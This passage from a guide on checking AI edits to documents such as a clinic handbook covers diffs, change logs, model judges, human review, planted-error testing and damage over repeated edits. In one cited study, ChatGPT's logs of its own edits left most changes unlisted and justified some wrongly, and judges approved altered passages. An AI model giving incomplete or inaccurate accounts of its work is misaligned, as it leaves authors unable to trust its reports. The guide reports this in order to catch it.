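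RINI adds both a preliminary audit and local edits to Retrieve-and-Revise, so the experiment can't separate their contributions to the large jump from 39.1 to 72.2 percent. I expect the audit to explain most of the extra repairs, since it identifies what is wrong, and the local edits to explain more of the preservation. The effect of local edits on preservation is uncertain, though, because Self-Revision returned complete proposals and still kept the method in all but one.

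Because of the limits, the program rejected 67 of the 360 sets of edits. Thirty replaced too much text in total, 23 had an ambiguous quotation or an empty replacement, ten touched a protected phrase and four contained an edit that was too long. In 44 of those 67 cases, the proposal that the program kept still had a problem that someone needed to fix. Returning the error to the model for another attempt, as Anthropic's tool does, might have produced acceptable edits in some of these cases.

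A handbook would need different limits. A cap of four edits blocks a new checking schedule that affects five sentences, and a ban on empty replacements blocks every plain deletion. The author can set the cap for each request. Small edits alone also don't protect a document over a long job, since basic file-editing tools have failed to reduce the damage that builds up over many rounds.

### Reviewing a rewrite as a diff

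An author can still check a rewritten document if a program compares it with the original. Pividori and Greene (2023), in *A publishing infrastructure for AI-assisted academic authoring*, built an early system that does this for Manubot, a tool for writing scientific papers collaboratively. It sent a paper to a GPT-3 model one paragraph at a time, with a prompt for each section. It returned the rewritten paragraphs as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that the author can inspect on GitHub and modify before accepting. The system put each sentence on its own line so that changing one sentence didn't mark the whole paragraph as new. If the model failed to return a paragraph, the system kept the original and added a note about the error.

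Pividori and Greene tried it on three of their own manuscripts. Many paragraphs improved, and the model corrected a wrong symbol in an equation that the human authors had missed. But in one paragraph it dropped a genetic screening experiment and described another that never took place, citing a section that didn't exist. In the paper about the tool itself, it added a formula for the cost of a revision and a false claim that it had been trained on papers from the manuscript's field.

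The diff showed the invented sentences next to the originals, but Pividori and Greene knew the invented ones were wrong because they had done the research. A colleague checking "twice daily" in someone else's handbook would see the same kind of highlighting without knowing what the author intended.

### Tracked changes in word processors

Word and Google Docs offer this kind of review without GitHub. Anthropic's *Use Claude for Word* describes a mode of the add-in that shows old wording as a deletion and new wording as an insertion, and the author accepts or rejects each change in Word's review pane. If the author selects a passage first, Claude edits only that passage. Google (2026) announced in April that edits Gemini suggests in Google Docs stay private until the user approves them. A July update from Google (2026) lets users ask for suggested edits that respond to a reviewer's comments.

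Microsoft's documentation is contradictory about whether its Copilot assistant can turn on Track Changes in Word. Hendrich (2026), in *Copilot in Word*, announced that users can turn on Track Changes from Copilot, which then marks changes word by word. A notice from Microsoft (2026) scheduled the general release for June and early July. But Microsoft's support page *Edit with Copilot in Word* warns that Copilot can't turn tracking on or off, and tracks its edits only if the user has already turned tracking on. The support page may be out of date, so it is safest to turn tracking on by hand before sending the request. The same page warns that Copilot may delete a comment when it edits the paragraph the comment belongs to, which a comparison of the text alone wouldn't reveal.

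Marking individual words makes changes easier to find. If the software deletes the whole fridge sentence and inserts a new one, the reader has to compare the two to find "must".

Tracking covers only the edits made while it is on, so the author should also keep an untouched copy of the source document and compare it with the final version. Word and Google Docs both have a command for this. Google Docs has accepted Word files without conversion since November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Google Docs Updates & Release Notes*.

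Hendrich also suggests asking Copilot to summarise the pending changes in a "Review Summary" at the top of the document. It is better to keep this change log in a separate file, because someone may distribute the handbook with the summary still in it.

### What a change log should contain

A diff lists what changed but not why. The model can supply the reasons in a log with six fields:

| Field | Entry for the temperature range | How to check it |
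|---|---|---|
| Place | Vaccine fridge, first sentence | A program finds the passage there |
| Before | the safe range | A program finds the words in the source document |
| After | 2–8 °C | A program finds the words in the new version |
| Reason | The policy states the range | A person reads it |
| Supporting passage | "Staff must keep vaccines between 2 °C and 8 °C" | A program confirms the quotation, and a person decides whether it supports the change |
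| Kind of change | Added threshold | A person compares it with the before and after fields |

The last field lets an author skim the entries marked "wording only" and read the additions and changed commitments closely. But the field can be wrong, because a model may treat replacing "should" with "must" as a clarification and label it "wording only".

The model generates the whole log as it would any other text, and the software doesn't record the model's changes as they happen. Lingard, Chandritilake and colleagues (2023) found in *Will ChatGPT's Free Language Editing Service Level the Playing Field* that such a log can be incomplete. Lingard, who studies academic writing, and six researchers whose first language isn't English asked the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, to edit 17 paragraphs of their papers and explain each change.

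ChatGPT listed 127 edits, but Lingard compared the texts and repeatedly found edits that were not on the lists. In one sentence it made ten changes but listed only two, a hyphen and the change from "one's own" to "their own". It left out the most useful change, splitting the sentence in two. Some of its explanations were also wrong, such as justifying longer phrases as more concise and describing "their own" as gender-neutral when "one's own" already was. Asking it to list every change didn't solve the problem, and neither did rewriting the prompt twice.

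That model is now very old, only one person compared the edits with the lists, and the study gives no overall rate of omissions. Today's models may be far more reliable. But computing a diff takes seconds, so an author has little reason to rely on the log being complete.

### Reconciling the log with the diff

Suppose the author supplies the storage policy, and the model returns the rewritten fridge sentence with this log:

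| Before | After | Reason | Supporting passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| the safe range | 2–8 °C | The policy states the range | "Staff must keep vaccines between 2 °C and 8 °C" |
| promptly | within 30 minutes | Staff need a clear deadline | None |

Both entries are accurate, and the second even admits that it has no support. A reader could easily take such a frank list for a complete one. A word-by-word diff of the two sentences gives a different picture:

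> Staff ~~should~~ **must** check the fridge temperature ~~regularly~~ **twice daily with a calibrated digital thermometer** and report readings outside ~~the safe range promptly~~ **2–8 °C within 30 minutes**.

Counting doesn't settle whether the log is complete. The log has two entries and the diff has three marked stretches, because a diff merges neighbouring changes, but the model made five changes. A better method is to apply only the logged edits to the source document:

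> Staff should check the fridge temperature regularly and report readings outside 2–8 °C within 30 minutes.

The author then compares this sentence with the model's version. Whatever still differs is missing from the log.

| Change | In the log? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| should → must | No | Restore "should" |
| regularly → twice daily | No | Restore "regularly" and ask about the schedule |
| Added "with a calibrated digital thermometer" | No | Remove it |
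| the safe range → 2–8 °C | Yes, with a passage | Check that the passage covers this fridge |
| promptly → within 30 minutes | Yes, without a passage | Restore "promptly" and ask about the deadline |

If the policy does cover this fridge, the sentence becomes:

> Staff should check the fridge temperature regularly and report readings outside 2–8 °C promptly.

Du and colleagues did the same kind of check on one of their repairs, and reapplying its four edits reproduced the final text exactly.

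The log can also describe a change that isn't in the new version. A program can catch this by checking whether the words in the "after" field appear at the stated place.

It is simpler still to make the log and the edit the same thing. The author asks for no rewritten sentence at all, only for log entries, and a program applies the before and after fields as anchored edits. A change that is missing from the log then never reaches the document. The instruction could be:

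> Return a list of edits, not the edited text. For each edit, copy the exact words to replace, using the shortest passage that occurs only once. Then give the new words, your reason, the passage that supports the change (or "none") and the kind of change. Put unrelated changes in separate entries.

A log entry can cover several changes but explain only one. If the model quotes the whole fridge sentence, replaces it with the new one and gives the reason as "states the temperature range", the log looks complete but doesn't explain the other four changes. The author should therefore compare the before and after fields of every long entry word by word.

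### Linking each change to its reason

Human editors have kept records like this for documents where the wording matters. Bossert, Kahrass and colleagues (2017), in *Participatory improvement of a template for informed consent documents in biobank research*, revised the German form that people sign when they donate samples and data to a research collection. Eleven focus groups discussed the form, seven of them before the first revision and four after it. The researchers marked their changes in the original document with three colours:

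| Colour | What stood behind the change |
|---|---|
| Green | A specific remark from at least two participants, with nobody opposed |
| Amber | A specific remark from one participant or one that others disputed, or a clear complaint without a specific remedy |
| Red | No direct request, but a need for consistency or a response to a general worry or misunderstanding |

One reader thought "body-materials" in line 15 sounded strange. The researchers replaced it with "biomaterials" throughout the document and gave this as an example of a red change, because nobody had asked for it outside line 15.

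The scheme also works fairly well for a model's edits. Green could mean that the new content appears directly in a supplied passage, amber that the edit request requires the change but doesn't specify the wording, and red that the change follows from another edit. A change that fits none of the three is unsupported. Assigning the colours takes human judgment, though. Bossert and colleagues did it themselves and found that some paragraphs needed several kinds of change at once. They also didn't test whether the colours reduced mistakes.

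The researchers also kept a separate record of the feedback, in which they gave each piece a code and noted how they had dealt with it, with a reason whenever they didn't follow a suggestion. A change log lists only changes, so it can't show a request that the model didn't act on. An author who sends a model twelve reviewer comments should number them and ask for an answer to each, including any that led to no change.

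## Checking an edited document for unsupported content

Even a careful prompt doesn't prevent all unsupported edits. Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their requests for paraphrases of scientific findings: keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported, and keep the original level of certainty. The instructions cut the share of paraphrases that shifted certainty from 50.6 to 40.1 percent. Without them, models strengthened claims 1.4 times as often as they weakened them, but with all three, models did both about equally often. A check therefore has to cover weakened claims as well as strengthened ones.

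The easiest check is to scan for particular words with a program, and the one that takes the most work is to have a person read the document carefully. It makes sense to run the easier checks first, so that the reader doesn't spend time on errors a program can find. But each check misses different errors, so a document that passes one still needs the next.

### Scanning the diff for words and numbers

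A program can list every word that the edit inserted or deleted and flag those that often add a fact or set a claim's strength. For a policy or a report, the list could start like this:

| Where in the diff | What to flag |
|---|---|
| Inserted | Figures, units, dates and number words such as "twice" |
| Inserted | Citations, and names of people, products, methods and standards |
| Inserted | "must", "shall", "always", "all", "only", "exactly", "proves" |
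| Deleted | "should", "may", "often", "some", "roughly", "possible", "suggests" |
| Deleted | "if", "unless", "except", "outside", "not" |

For scientific papers, a tutorial by Whang and Dombrowski also covers reporting verbs, verb tense, and evaluative adjectives and adverbs.

Deleted words matter as much as inserted ones. According to *Possible or Definite?* (2026), a benchmark of how well models preserve uncertainty about diagnoses, the most common error was to remove the sign of uncertainty altogether, as when "possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia". Checking only the inserted words would miss this error.

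Checking sentences against a fixed list of phrases can catch unsupported content that prompt instructions fail to prevent. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, needed sentences padded with harmless filler for an experiment. The model that wrote them kept adding phrases such as "as is well known", which made claims that weren't in the evidence. Human annotators judged that 67.4 percent of 46 padded sentences claimed more or less than the originals. Three revisions of the prompt didn't solve the problem, but a program that rejected sentences containing any listed phrase cut the share to 10.9 percent.

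The scan misses additions made of ordinary words. "With a calibrated digital thermometer" contains no number, name or strong verb, so the list above would not catch it. The scan would also miss the swap in the student essay, where a model reversed the two sides of a comparison but left "do not outweigh" in place. In Yang and Wang's paragraph edits, a mechanical comparison of items such as numbers and citations found only about three in ten of the known failures.

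Some flagged changes are false alarms because they are supported or only look new. The scan will flag "2–8 °C" even if the storage policy contains it, and it will flag "2" where the source had "two". If the model moves a sentence, a diff may show every number in it as both deleted and inserted.

To reduce the false alarms, it is safer to ignore a word only when it also appears in the source version of the same sentence. Ignoring any word that appears somewhere in the supplied material would let "must" through, because the storage policy uses that word in a different rule.

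### Testing each new claim against the source

In the next check, the author looks for a passage that supports each change of content. A sentence can contain several claims, as the edited fridge sentence does, so the author has to separate them first.

Changed commitments are harder to test this way, because the source does contain a passage on the same subject. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, suggests looking for a situation that the source permits and the edit rules out. In one of his passages, a mineral sample holds "roughly 1.5 percent water". Suppose an edit changes "roughly" to "exactly". If the true value were 1.49 percent, the original description would still be right, but the edited one would be wrong. The edit has therefore changed the claim, and the reader can tell without knowing how much water the sample holds.

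For the handbook, the situation could be a site that checks its fridge once every morning, which fits "regularly" in the source but not "twice daily" in the edit. To find weakened claims and lost conditions, the author reverses the test and looks for a situation that the edit permits but the source rules out.

Automatic claim-support checkers take a claim and a source text and score how well the source supports the claim. This should work for plain additions, but Chen and colleagues argue that such a score is the wrong tool for overstated claims, because the source may broadly support a sentence that still overstates what the source says. They didn't measure how often the checkers fail in this way. False alarms are also a problem. Kaliutau cites work by Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2026) in which harmless rewording changed the scores of automatic consistency checks on long texts.

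Overall similarity scores are even less useful. In *Possible or Definite?*, BERTScore, a standard measure of how closely two texts match, stayed around 82 percent in every condition, even though the models had changed how certain the diagnoses were. Belem and colleagues also tested older programs trained specifically to rate how certain a text sounds. These programs rate each text by itself, and their ratings were so uniformly high that they couldn't reliably distinguish a moderately certain sentence from a very certain one.

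None of these results shows how often automatic checkers catch invented deadlines or methods in an edited document. Anyone who wants to rely on a checker for this should first measure how many errors it catches in edits with known errors.

### Asking a model judge

A model judge compares the edited text with the source to judge whether the meaning is the same. It can detect a swapped comparison or an added detail, such as a thermometer the source never mentions, without a list of words to look for. But it may also treat a change as too small to matter.

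Kaliutau tested this with changes in how strongly a text commits to a claim. He notes that models and rewrites are known to shift certainty in clinical, legal and scientific text, citing *Epistemic Erosion* by Nnamdi, Wang and colleagues (2026), whose subtitle calls this "an error class beyond hallucination". He asked whether a judge would give the same verdict on one such change when the surrounding text also changed.

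He took 80 short passages, all in English and on different topics, and planted one change in each. Forty altered a modal verb or similar word, as in "may" to "will". Another 29 altered a frequency or quantity, such as "some streams" to "all streams", and 11 altered precision. The judges saw each altered passage in three conditions:

1. The planted change was the only one.
2. A model had also reworded the rest of the passage but copied the altered sentence exactly.
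3. The judges saw the same reworded passage, and their prompt included a short checklist.

With the basic prompt, the judges had to decide whether each candidate preserved the meaning of the source. With the checklist, they had to check factual claims, qualifications, negation, possibility versus necessity, frequency, scope and causal claims. They also had to reject any text that changed the level of certainty or added or omitted a claim, even if the topic and gist matched.

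Every altered passage should have failed. These are the numbers that the judges wrongly approved, out of the usable answers:

| Judge | Planted change only | Rest reworded too | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

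Kaliutau measured the effect of rewording on each judge using only the passages for which that judge gave a usable answer in both conditions. DeepSeek had 70 such passages. It approved 42 of them after the rewording but not before, and none before but not after, so its false approval rate rose by 60.0 percentage points (42/70). The rise was 35.1 points for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 23.3 for GLM.

The checklist, which takes only a few lines of the prompt, reduced false approvals by 76.0 points for DeepSeek, 54.5 for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 24.0 for GLM. However, Gemma still approved almost a quarter of the altered passages.

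Some judges identified the change but still approved the text. One source passage began "We often mistake familiarity for understanding", and the planted change replaced "often" with "always". DeepSeek rejected the altered sentence when the rest of the passage was intact. When the rest was reworded, it approved the passage, with the explanation that the "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" didn't alter the overall meaning. With the checklist, it rejected the same text and cited the change in frequency.

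This was not the only such case. In 13 of Qwen's 27 false approvals of reworded passages, the explanation contained both the original word and its replacement. The words may sometimes have appeared for another reason, but a judge's explanations are worth reading as well as its verdicts. None of Gemma's 61 explanations contained both words, so reading them would have helped less.

### How far to trust the result

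The experiment shows that the judges can fail badly, but it doesn't give an error rate for ordinary edits. One person or assistant selected the passages because the planted changes were clear. One model, Gemma, did all the rewording, so it judged its own prose in two of the conditions. That may have made it more lenient, but Gemma was also the worst judge of the passages it hadn't reworded, and DeepSeek was nearly as lenient with Gemma's text.

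A review of 24 of the reworded passages found that the rewording may have changed the meaning in other ways in 20 of them. This should have given the judges more reason to reject those passages, which makes the false approvals look worse. In at least one passage, though, the sentence after the planted "always" gave an exception to it, so approving that passage may have been defensible.

Of 960 planned answers, 36 were missing or unusable. Kaliutau had decided in advance that each comparison needed usable pairs for at least 95 percent of the passages, and that the judges had to get nearly all of the control texts right. Only three of the eight comparisons met both conditions. But every effect kept its direction even when he filled in the missing answers in the least favourable way, so the missing answers can't explain the overall pattern.

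The larger gap is that Kaliutau didn't test how often judges reject faithful paraphrases. The control texts were versions that differed from the source only in their heading, which judges should accept, and outright denials of the source, which they should reject. The judges accepted 909 of the 924 versions with a new heading and rejected every denial. But a new heading is much easier to accept than a faithful paraphrase, so a judge with the checklist might still reject many good edits. GLM's results give some reason for concern, since it accepted 74 of 78 versions with a new heading without the checklist and 69 of 77 with it.

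The first two columns of the table may be the most useful for an author to compare. GLM and Qwen approved only one of 152 altered passages when nothing else had changed. If the model returns its changes as anchored edits, the author can apply them one at a time and have the judge check each one in an otherwise unchanged passage. This is close to the condition in which the judges did best.

### Showing the judge both versions

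Kaliutau's judges could compare the edited text with the original. Chen and colleagues gave seven judges a different task, grading whether a claim, scientific or otherwise, went beyond its evidence. They altered the claim slightly, didn't tell the judges what was different, and recorded how often the verdict changed.

The judges kept their verdict after 94.5 percent of harmless edits, such as a change of format, but changed it after only 31.9 percent of edits that made a claim go further than before. Three people independently labelled the edits, and Chen and colleagues kept only those that a majority agreed had changed the claim.

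| Edit to the claim | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier ("some" to "all") | 44.5% |
| Extended to a neighbouring field | 44.5% |
| Condition removed | 37.9% |
| One observation restated as a general fact | 35.8% |
| Wider population | 29.9% |
| Intensifier added ("substantially") | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed ("may") | 21.0% |
| Harmless: sentence reordered | 8.4% |
| Harmless: more or less formal style | 5.3% |
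| Harmless: new format | 2.9% |

The judges were better at detecting edits that made a claim cover more cases than edits that committed its author to it more firmly. All seven showed this difference, though it was tiny for Llama 4 Scout. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict after 56.1 percent of the edits that mattered, and Llama 4 Scout after 9.3 percent.

Consistent verdicts therefore don't prove that a judge is accurate. A judge that approves everything gives the same verdict when the formatting changes, so an author who checks only for consistency would think it reliable.

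The two studies used different models, texts and questions, so their percentages aren't comparable. Still, asking whether a sentence goes too far is probably the harder task, since nothing marks the place where "may" used to be. Belem and colleagues chose to have their judge compare two texts directly for a similar reason. Their procedure is easy to copy:

1. Call the texts A and B, so that the judge doesn't know which is the original.
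2. Have the judge list the words that make each text sound more or less certain.
3. Ask which text is more certain, on a five-point scale with "no clear difference" in the middle.
4. Repeat with the order reversed, and treat the pair as a tie if the two answers point in opposite directions.

This judge's rankings had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human opinion, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual's, where 1 is perfect agreement. Neither figure is high. A person should review ties on sentences that matter, because a tie can mean that the judge failed to make a sound comparison.

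A word-by-word diff shows the judge exactly what changed. In an earlier study of 40 topics, Kaliutau tried giving judges these diffs as well as the checklist, and the checklist reduced false approvals the most. An author can include both, since a diff is easy to produce.

A prompt for judging one edit could combine his checklist with questions like those in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026), which breaks the evaluation of summaries into small questions:

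> Compare BEFORE and AFTER. The words that differ are marked. For each difference, answer:
>
> 1. Does AFTER contain a fact, figure, method or condition that BEFORE lacks? If so, quote the passage in the SUPPLIED MATERIAL that supports it, or write "none".
> 2. Does AFTER drop a condition, exception or reason?
> 3. Does AFTER present something as more or less certain, frequent, exact or compulsory than BEFORE?
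> 4. Does AFTER turn a sequence or an association into a cause?
>
> Reject the edit if any change lacks support, even if the change is small and the general message is the same.

The last line is there because of answers like DeepSeek's. Nobody has tested this exact prompt, and it is so strict that it will produce false alarms. For example, when a model splits a sentence in two, the judge may treat the missing "and" as a lost connection.

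### Asking a person

A person who knows the subject can catch errors that comparing the texts would not reveal, such as a temperature range taken from the policy for a different fridge. But people also miss errors, and they miss some kinds more often than others.

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial, published as a preprint, in a children's emergency department. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents either assembled from standard templates or drafted by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 cases, 58 of them with model drafts, and doctors reviewed each draft before signing it.

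The doctors removed 18 of the 22 unsupported additions the model had made, but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly.

The difference is plausible. An unsupported addition describes something the doctor never saw or did, so it looks out of place. A wrongly expanded abbreviation looks natural because the abbreviation is in the notes and the expansion is a real medical term. "MS", for example, can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis. In a handbook, the equivalent error would be expanding the name of a form or committee incorrectly.

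No one rated any error in the final documents as seriously consequential. The trial took place at a single hospital and the error counts are small, but it shows why the amount of editing is poor evidence of a good review. The doctors changed 48 of the 58 drafts and still left most of the wrong expansions in place.

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* found a similar weakness in summaries of hospital stays. Junior doctors edited summaries written by a model and by physicians, and made over 20 percent fewer edits to the model's. Senior doctors then rated the two edited versions as equal in overall quality, but rated the model's about one point worse on a ten-point scale for made-up content. They considered most of these errors minor and attributed many to awkward wording or events in the wrong order. Reviewers may check a fluent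 draft less carefully than they should.

Reviewing and editing a model's draft doesn't always take less time than writing from scratch. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a small trial at Kyoto University Hospital, 17 doctors wrote discharge summaries and referrals for simulated patients. Those who edited a model's draft were about 59 seconds faster per summary on average than those who wrote from scratch, but the uncertainty ranged from 151 seconds faster to 32 seconds slower. For referrals, editing a draft took longer than writing from scratch.

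An author can make a reviewer's job easier by providing a change log that matches the diff instead of a clean copy of the new document. It probably also helps to give the reviewer specific questions, such as whether every abbreviation is expanded correctly, whether the steps are still in order, and whether each passage concerns the same fridge. These questions are based on the errors that doctors missed, but the studies didn't test whether asking them would have helped.

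Reviewers can also disagree about what counts as a change. When Chen and colleagues had three people label edits that named something more precisely, one thought that 32 of 46 changed the claim, while the other two almost never thought so. The labelling instructions didn't cover such edits. An organisation that uses several reviewers should decide beforehand how to treat them, or its false alarms will depend on who reviews the document.

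### Planting errors to measure the miss rate

An author who finds eight errors in an edited handbook doesn't know whether there were eight or twenty. Planting known errors gives an estimate, and Kaliutau's experiment is a good pattern for it:

1. Choose passages like the ones the check will meet in practice, and make sure that they are faithful to begin with.
2. Plant 40 unsupported edits, for example ten additions, ten changed commitments, ten altered facts and ten deletions. Record where each one is.
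3. Add about 40 harmless rewordings to measure false alarms.
4. If the real edits are full rewrites, have a model reword the rest of each passage too, and then confirm that the planted errors are still there.
5. Mix everything up and run the check exactly as usual. The reviewer or judge shouldn't know which edits are planted.

Step 4 matters because an easy test makes a checker look better than it is. GLM missed nothing in Kaliutau's passages when the planted change was the only edit, but it missed 18 of 78 after the rewording.

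Suppose that the check catches 30 of the 40 planted edits. It missed 10, so the estimated miss rate p is 10/40, or 25 percent. Forty is a small sample, however, and another forty would probably give a somewhat different number. A common way of expressing this is the Wilson interval, where n is the number of planted edits and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

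With p = 0.25 and n = 40, this gives 0.14 and 0.40, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 40 percent. More precisely, if the test were repeated many times, about 95 percent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. A check that misses 40 percent of errors would miss ten or fewer of 40 only a few percent of the time.

Planting four times as many edits only halves the width of the interval. If the check missed 40 of 160 planted edits, the estimate would still be 25 percent, and the interval would run from 19 to 32 percent. Even a check that caught all of 40 planted edits could have a true miss rate of up to about 9 percent.

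For the doctors' results, the same formula gives intervals of 7 to 39 percent for the additions they missed and 52 to 87 percent for the abbreviations. The intervals are wide, but they don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The author can use the check's miss rate to estimate how many errors remain in a real document. Suppose the check finds 12 genuine unsupported edits. If its miss rate is 25 percent, there were about 12/0.75 = 16 to begin with, and about four are left. With a miss rate of 14 percent, about two would be left, and with 40 percent, about eight. Leaving that many errors may be acceptable in a staff newsletter, but in a vaccine procedure it's a reason to add another check.

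An overall miss rate may not show that a check misses every error of one kind. A word scan might catch all ten added figures, all ten altered numbers and all ten deleted conditions, but none of ten changes that present a sequence of events as cause and effect. It would miss 25 percent of the changes overall, but 100 percent of those involving causal claims. The author should therefore also count the misses by kind, although ten edits of each kind give only a rough figure.

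To estimate how many errors two checks miss together, it is better to run the planted edits through the whole sequence and count the errors that remain than to multiply the separate miss rates. If a judge misses 25 percent of errors and a reviewer misses 20 percent, they would together miss 5 percent only if their mistakes were unrelated. That is usually not the case. An intensifier that the judge misses, for example, is probably also easy for a person to overlook.

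A test with planted errors measures the miss rate accurately only if those errors resemble real ones. People tend to plant obvious errors, which makes the test underestimate the miss rate. The best source of realistic errors is a record of unsupported edits that models have made in earlier versions of the same kind of document. The author also has to remove the planted errors afterward, which is easiest if they were added only to a copy.

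### The checks on the fridge sentence

Suppose that the handbook's author has supplied the storage policy for the vaccine fridge and gets back the sentence with its five changes. A scan that uses the list above would give this:

| Change | Word scan |
|---|---|
| should → must | Flags both words |
| regularly → twice daily | Flags "twice" |
| Added "with a calibrated digital thermometer" | Flags nothing |
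| the safe range → 2–8 °C | Flags the figures |
| promptly → within 30 minutes | Flags the figure |

The scan wrongly flags the temperature range and misses the thermometer. The search for supporting passages corrects both errors because it finds a passage for the temperature range but none for the thermometer. A judge would add little after that, but a person still has to confirm that the sentence is about the vaccine fridge and not the one in the staff kitchen.

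A subtler edit shows where the judge and the person are needed. Suppose that the model had returned this:

> Check the fridge temperature regularly, and report readings outside 2–8 °C promptly.

The edited sentence is clearer and shorter, and the policy supports its only new fact. The scan finds no "must" but flags that "should" has gone. A judge without a checklist could easily call the sentence a faithful paraphrase. A judge with the checklist might flag that a recommendation has become an instruction, or might accept the imperative as ordinary handbook style. Both readings are reasonable, so the author has to decide whether someone who forgets a check one Friday has ignored advice or broken a rule.

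## Editing the same document over many rounds

A handbook seldom gets just one edit. Its author may ask for a shorter version, then a more direct one, then one that matches the other rules, and each request starts from whatever the model returned last. The fridge sentence could go through three invented rounds like these:

| Round | Edit request | Sentence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Staff should check the fridge temperature regularly and report readings outside the safe range promptly. |
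| 1 | Make this shorter | Staff should check the fridge temperature daily and report unsafe readings promptly. |
| 2 | Make this more direct | Check the fridge temperature daily and report unsafe readings the same day. |
| 3 | Match the style of the other rules | Staff must check the fridge temperature daily and report unsafe readings the same day. |

A reviewer who compares round 3 with round 2 sees "Check" become "Staff must check", which looks like a style change. Only a comparison with the original shows that "should" has become "must". The model also added a frequency in round 1 and a deadline in round 2. If nobody objected at the time, both are still in the text, but the diff for round 3 doesn't mark them as changes.

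Checking each round helps, but the unsupported edits that the check misses accumulate. If every round introduces one unsupported edit and the check misses a quarter of them, about five will remain in the document after twenty rounds.

### Edits that should cancel out

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this kind of damage without having anyone read the results. Their test, DELEGATE-52, has 310 work settings from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, fiction and music notation. Each setting contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, several editing tasks, and some files on the same topic that the tasks don't require.

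Every task comes with its reverse. In one accounting task, the model has to split a non-profit organisation's ledger into a separate file for each type of expense. In a new session, the model gets those files and has to merge them into one ledger in date order. A model that made no mistakes would reproduce the original ledger, so any meaningful difference is damage. The test repeats this round trip ten times, each starting from the result of the last, for 20 edits in all. Laban told VentureBeat that the models don't know which steps are reversals (*Frontier AI models don't just delete document content*).

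For each field, a program breaks the two versions into their parts and scores how well they match. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40 percent of the score and the tips for 20 percent. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. A score of 75 therefore means that the document has lost a quarter of the possible points, which can differ from the share of its words that are wrong.

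Laban and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rate how well the two versions matched. For pairs of similar length, its ratings correlated at only 0.47 with the field-specific scores. Asking a model whether a long document has kept its meaning is therefore a weak check, even when the model is given both versions.

### What was left after 20 edits

All 19 models damaged the documents. These are the average scores for some of them, where 100 is an undamaged document:

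| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The three best models lost about 25 points on average, and the average loss across all models was about 50. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after the first round trip but nearly 16 points apart after the tenth, so an author couldn't have told from a short trial which one to use.

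Results also varied by field. Laban and colleagues called a model ready for a field if it still scored at least 98 after 20 edits. Python code was the only field where most models were ready, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was ready in 11 of the 52 fields. In single round trips with GPT-5.2, documents made mostly of ordinary prose tended to lose more than repetitive, structured ones, and a staff handbook is closer to ordinary prose.

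GPT-5.4 lost 5.7 percent in its first round trip. If it had lost the same share every time, the score after ten would have been

100 × 0.943¹⁰ ≈ 56

The observed score was 71.5, an average loss of about 3.3 percent per round trip. The losses were very small by the end, and in the last round trip the score fell only from 72.1 to 71.5.

This slowing may be partly due to repetition, and it doesn't show that the model became more careful. Most settings had fewer than ten tasks, so the later round trips repeated earlier ones. In a separate test with one setting per field, GPT-5.4 ended with a score of 87.1 when it repeated a single task ten times, but 66.9 when the tasks varied. Laban and colleagues suspect that the losses would have been larger if no task had repeated. Writers seldom make the same request ten times, so the varied condition is closer to real editing.

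Averaging alone can also produce a slowdown. Suppose that half of the documents are easy and lose nothing, while the other half are hard and lose 11.4 percent in every round trip. The average after one round trip is 94.3, the same as GPT-5.4's. After ten, the easy documents are still at 100 and the hard ones are at about 30, so the average is 65, rather than the 56 it would be if every document lost 5.7 percent each time. The average falls more slowly because the hard documents have less left to lose, even though they lose the same share every time.

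When the researchers extended the test to 100 edits, GPT-5.4's score kept falling, from 72.9 after 20 edits to 66.2 after 50 and 58.7 after 100.

### Rare, large failures

The average curves look smooth, but individual documents didn't decline smoothly. Many round trips did almost no damage, and then a single one took 10 to 30 points or more. Laban and colleagues counted any drop of at least 10 points in one round trip as a critical failure. For the three best models, these failures caused 81 to 86 percent of the total loss:

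| Model | Runs with a critical failure in the first round trip | Runs with at least one by the tenth | Share of total loss from critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 38.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.7% | 49.7% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.2% | 80.9% |

One clean edit is weak evidence that a model can make twenty, mainly because the first critical failure often comes later. About 86.1 percent of GPT-5.4's runs got through the first round trip without a critical failure, but 41.3 percent of all its runs had their first one after that. So about 48 percent of the runs that got through the first round trip had a critical failure before the end.

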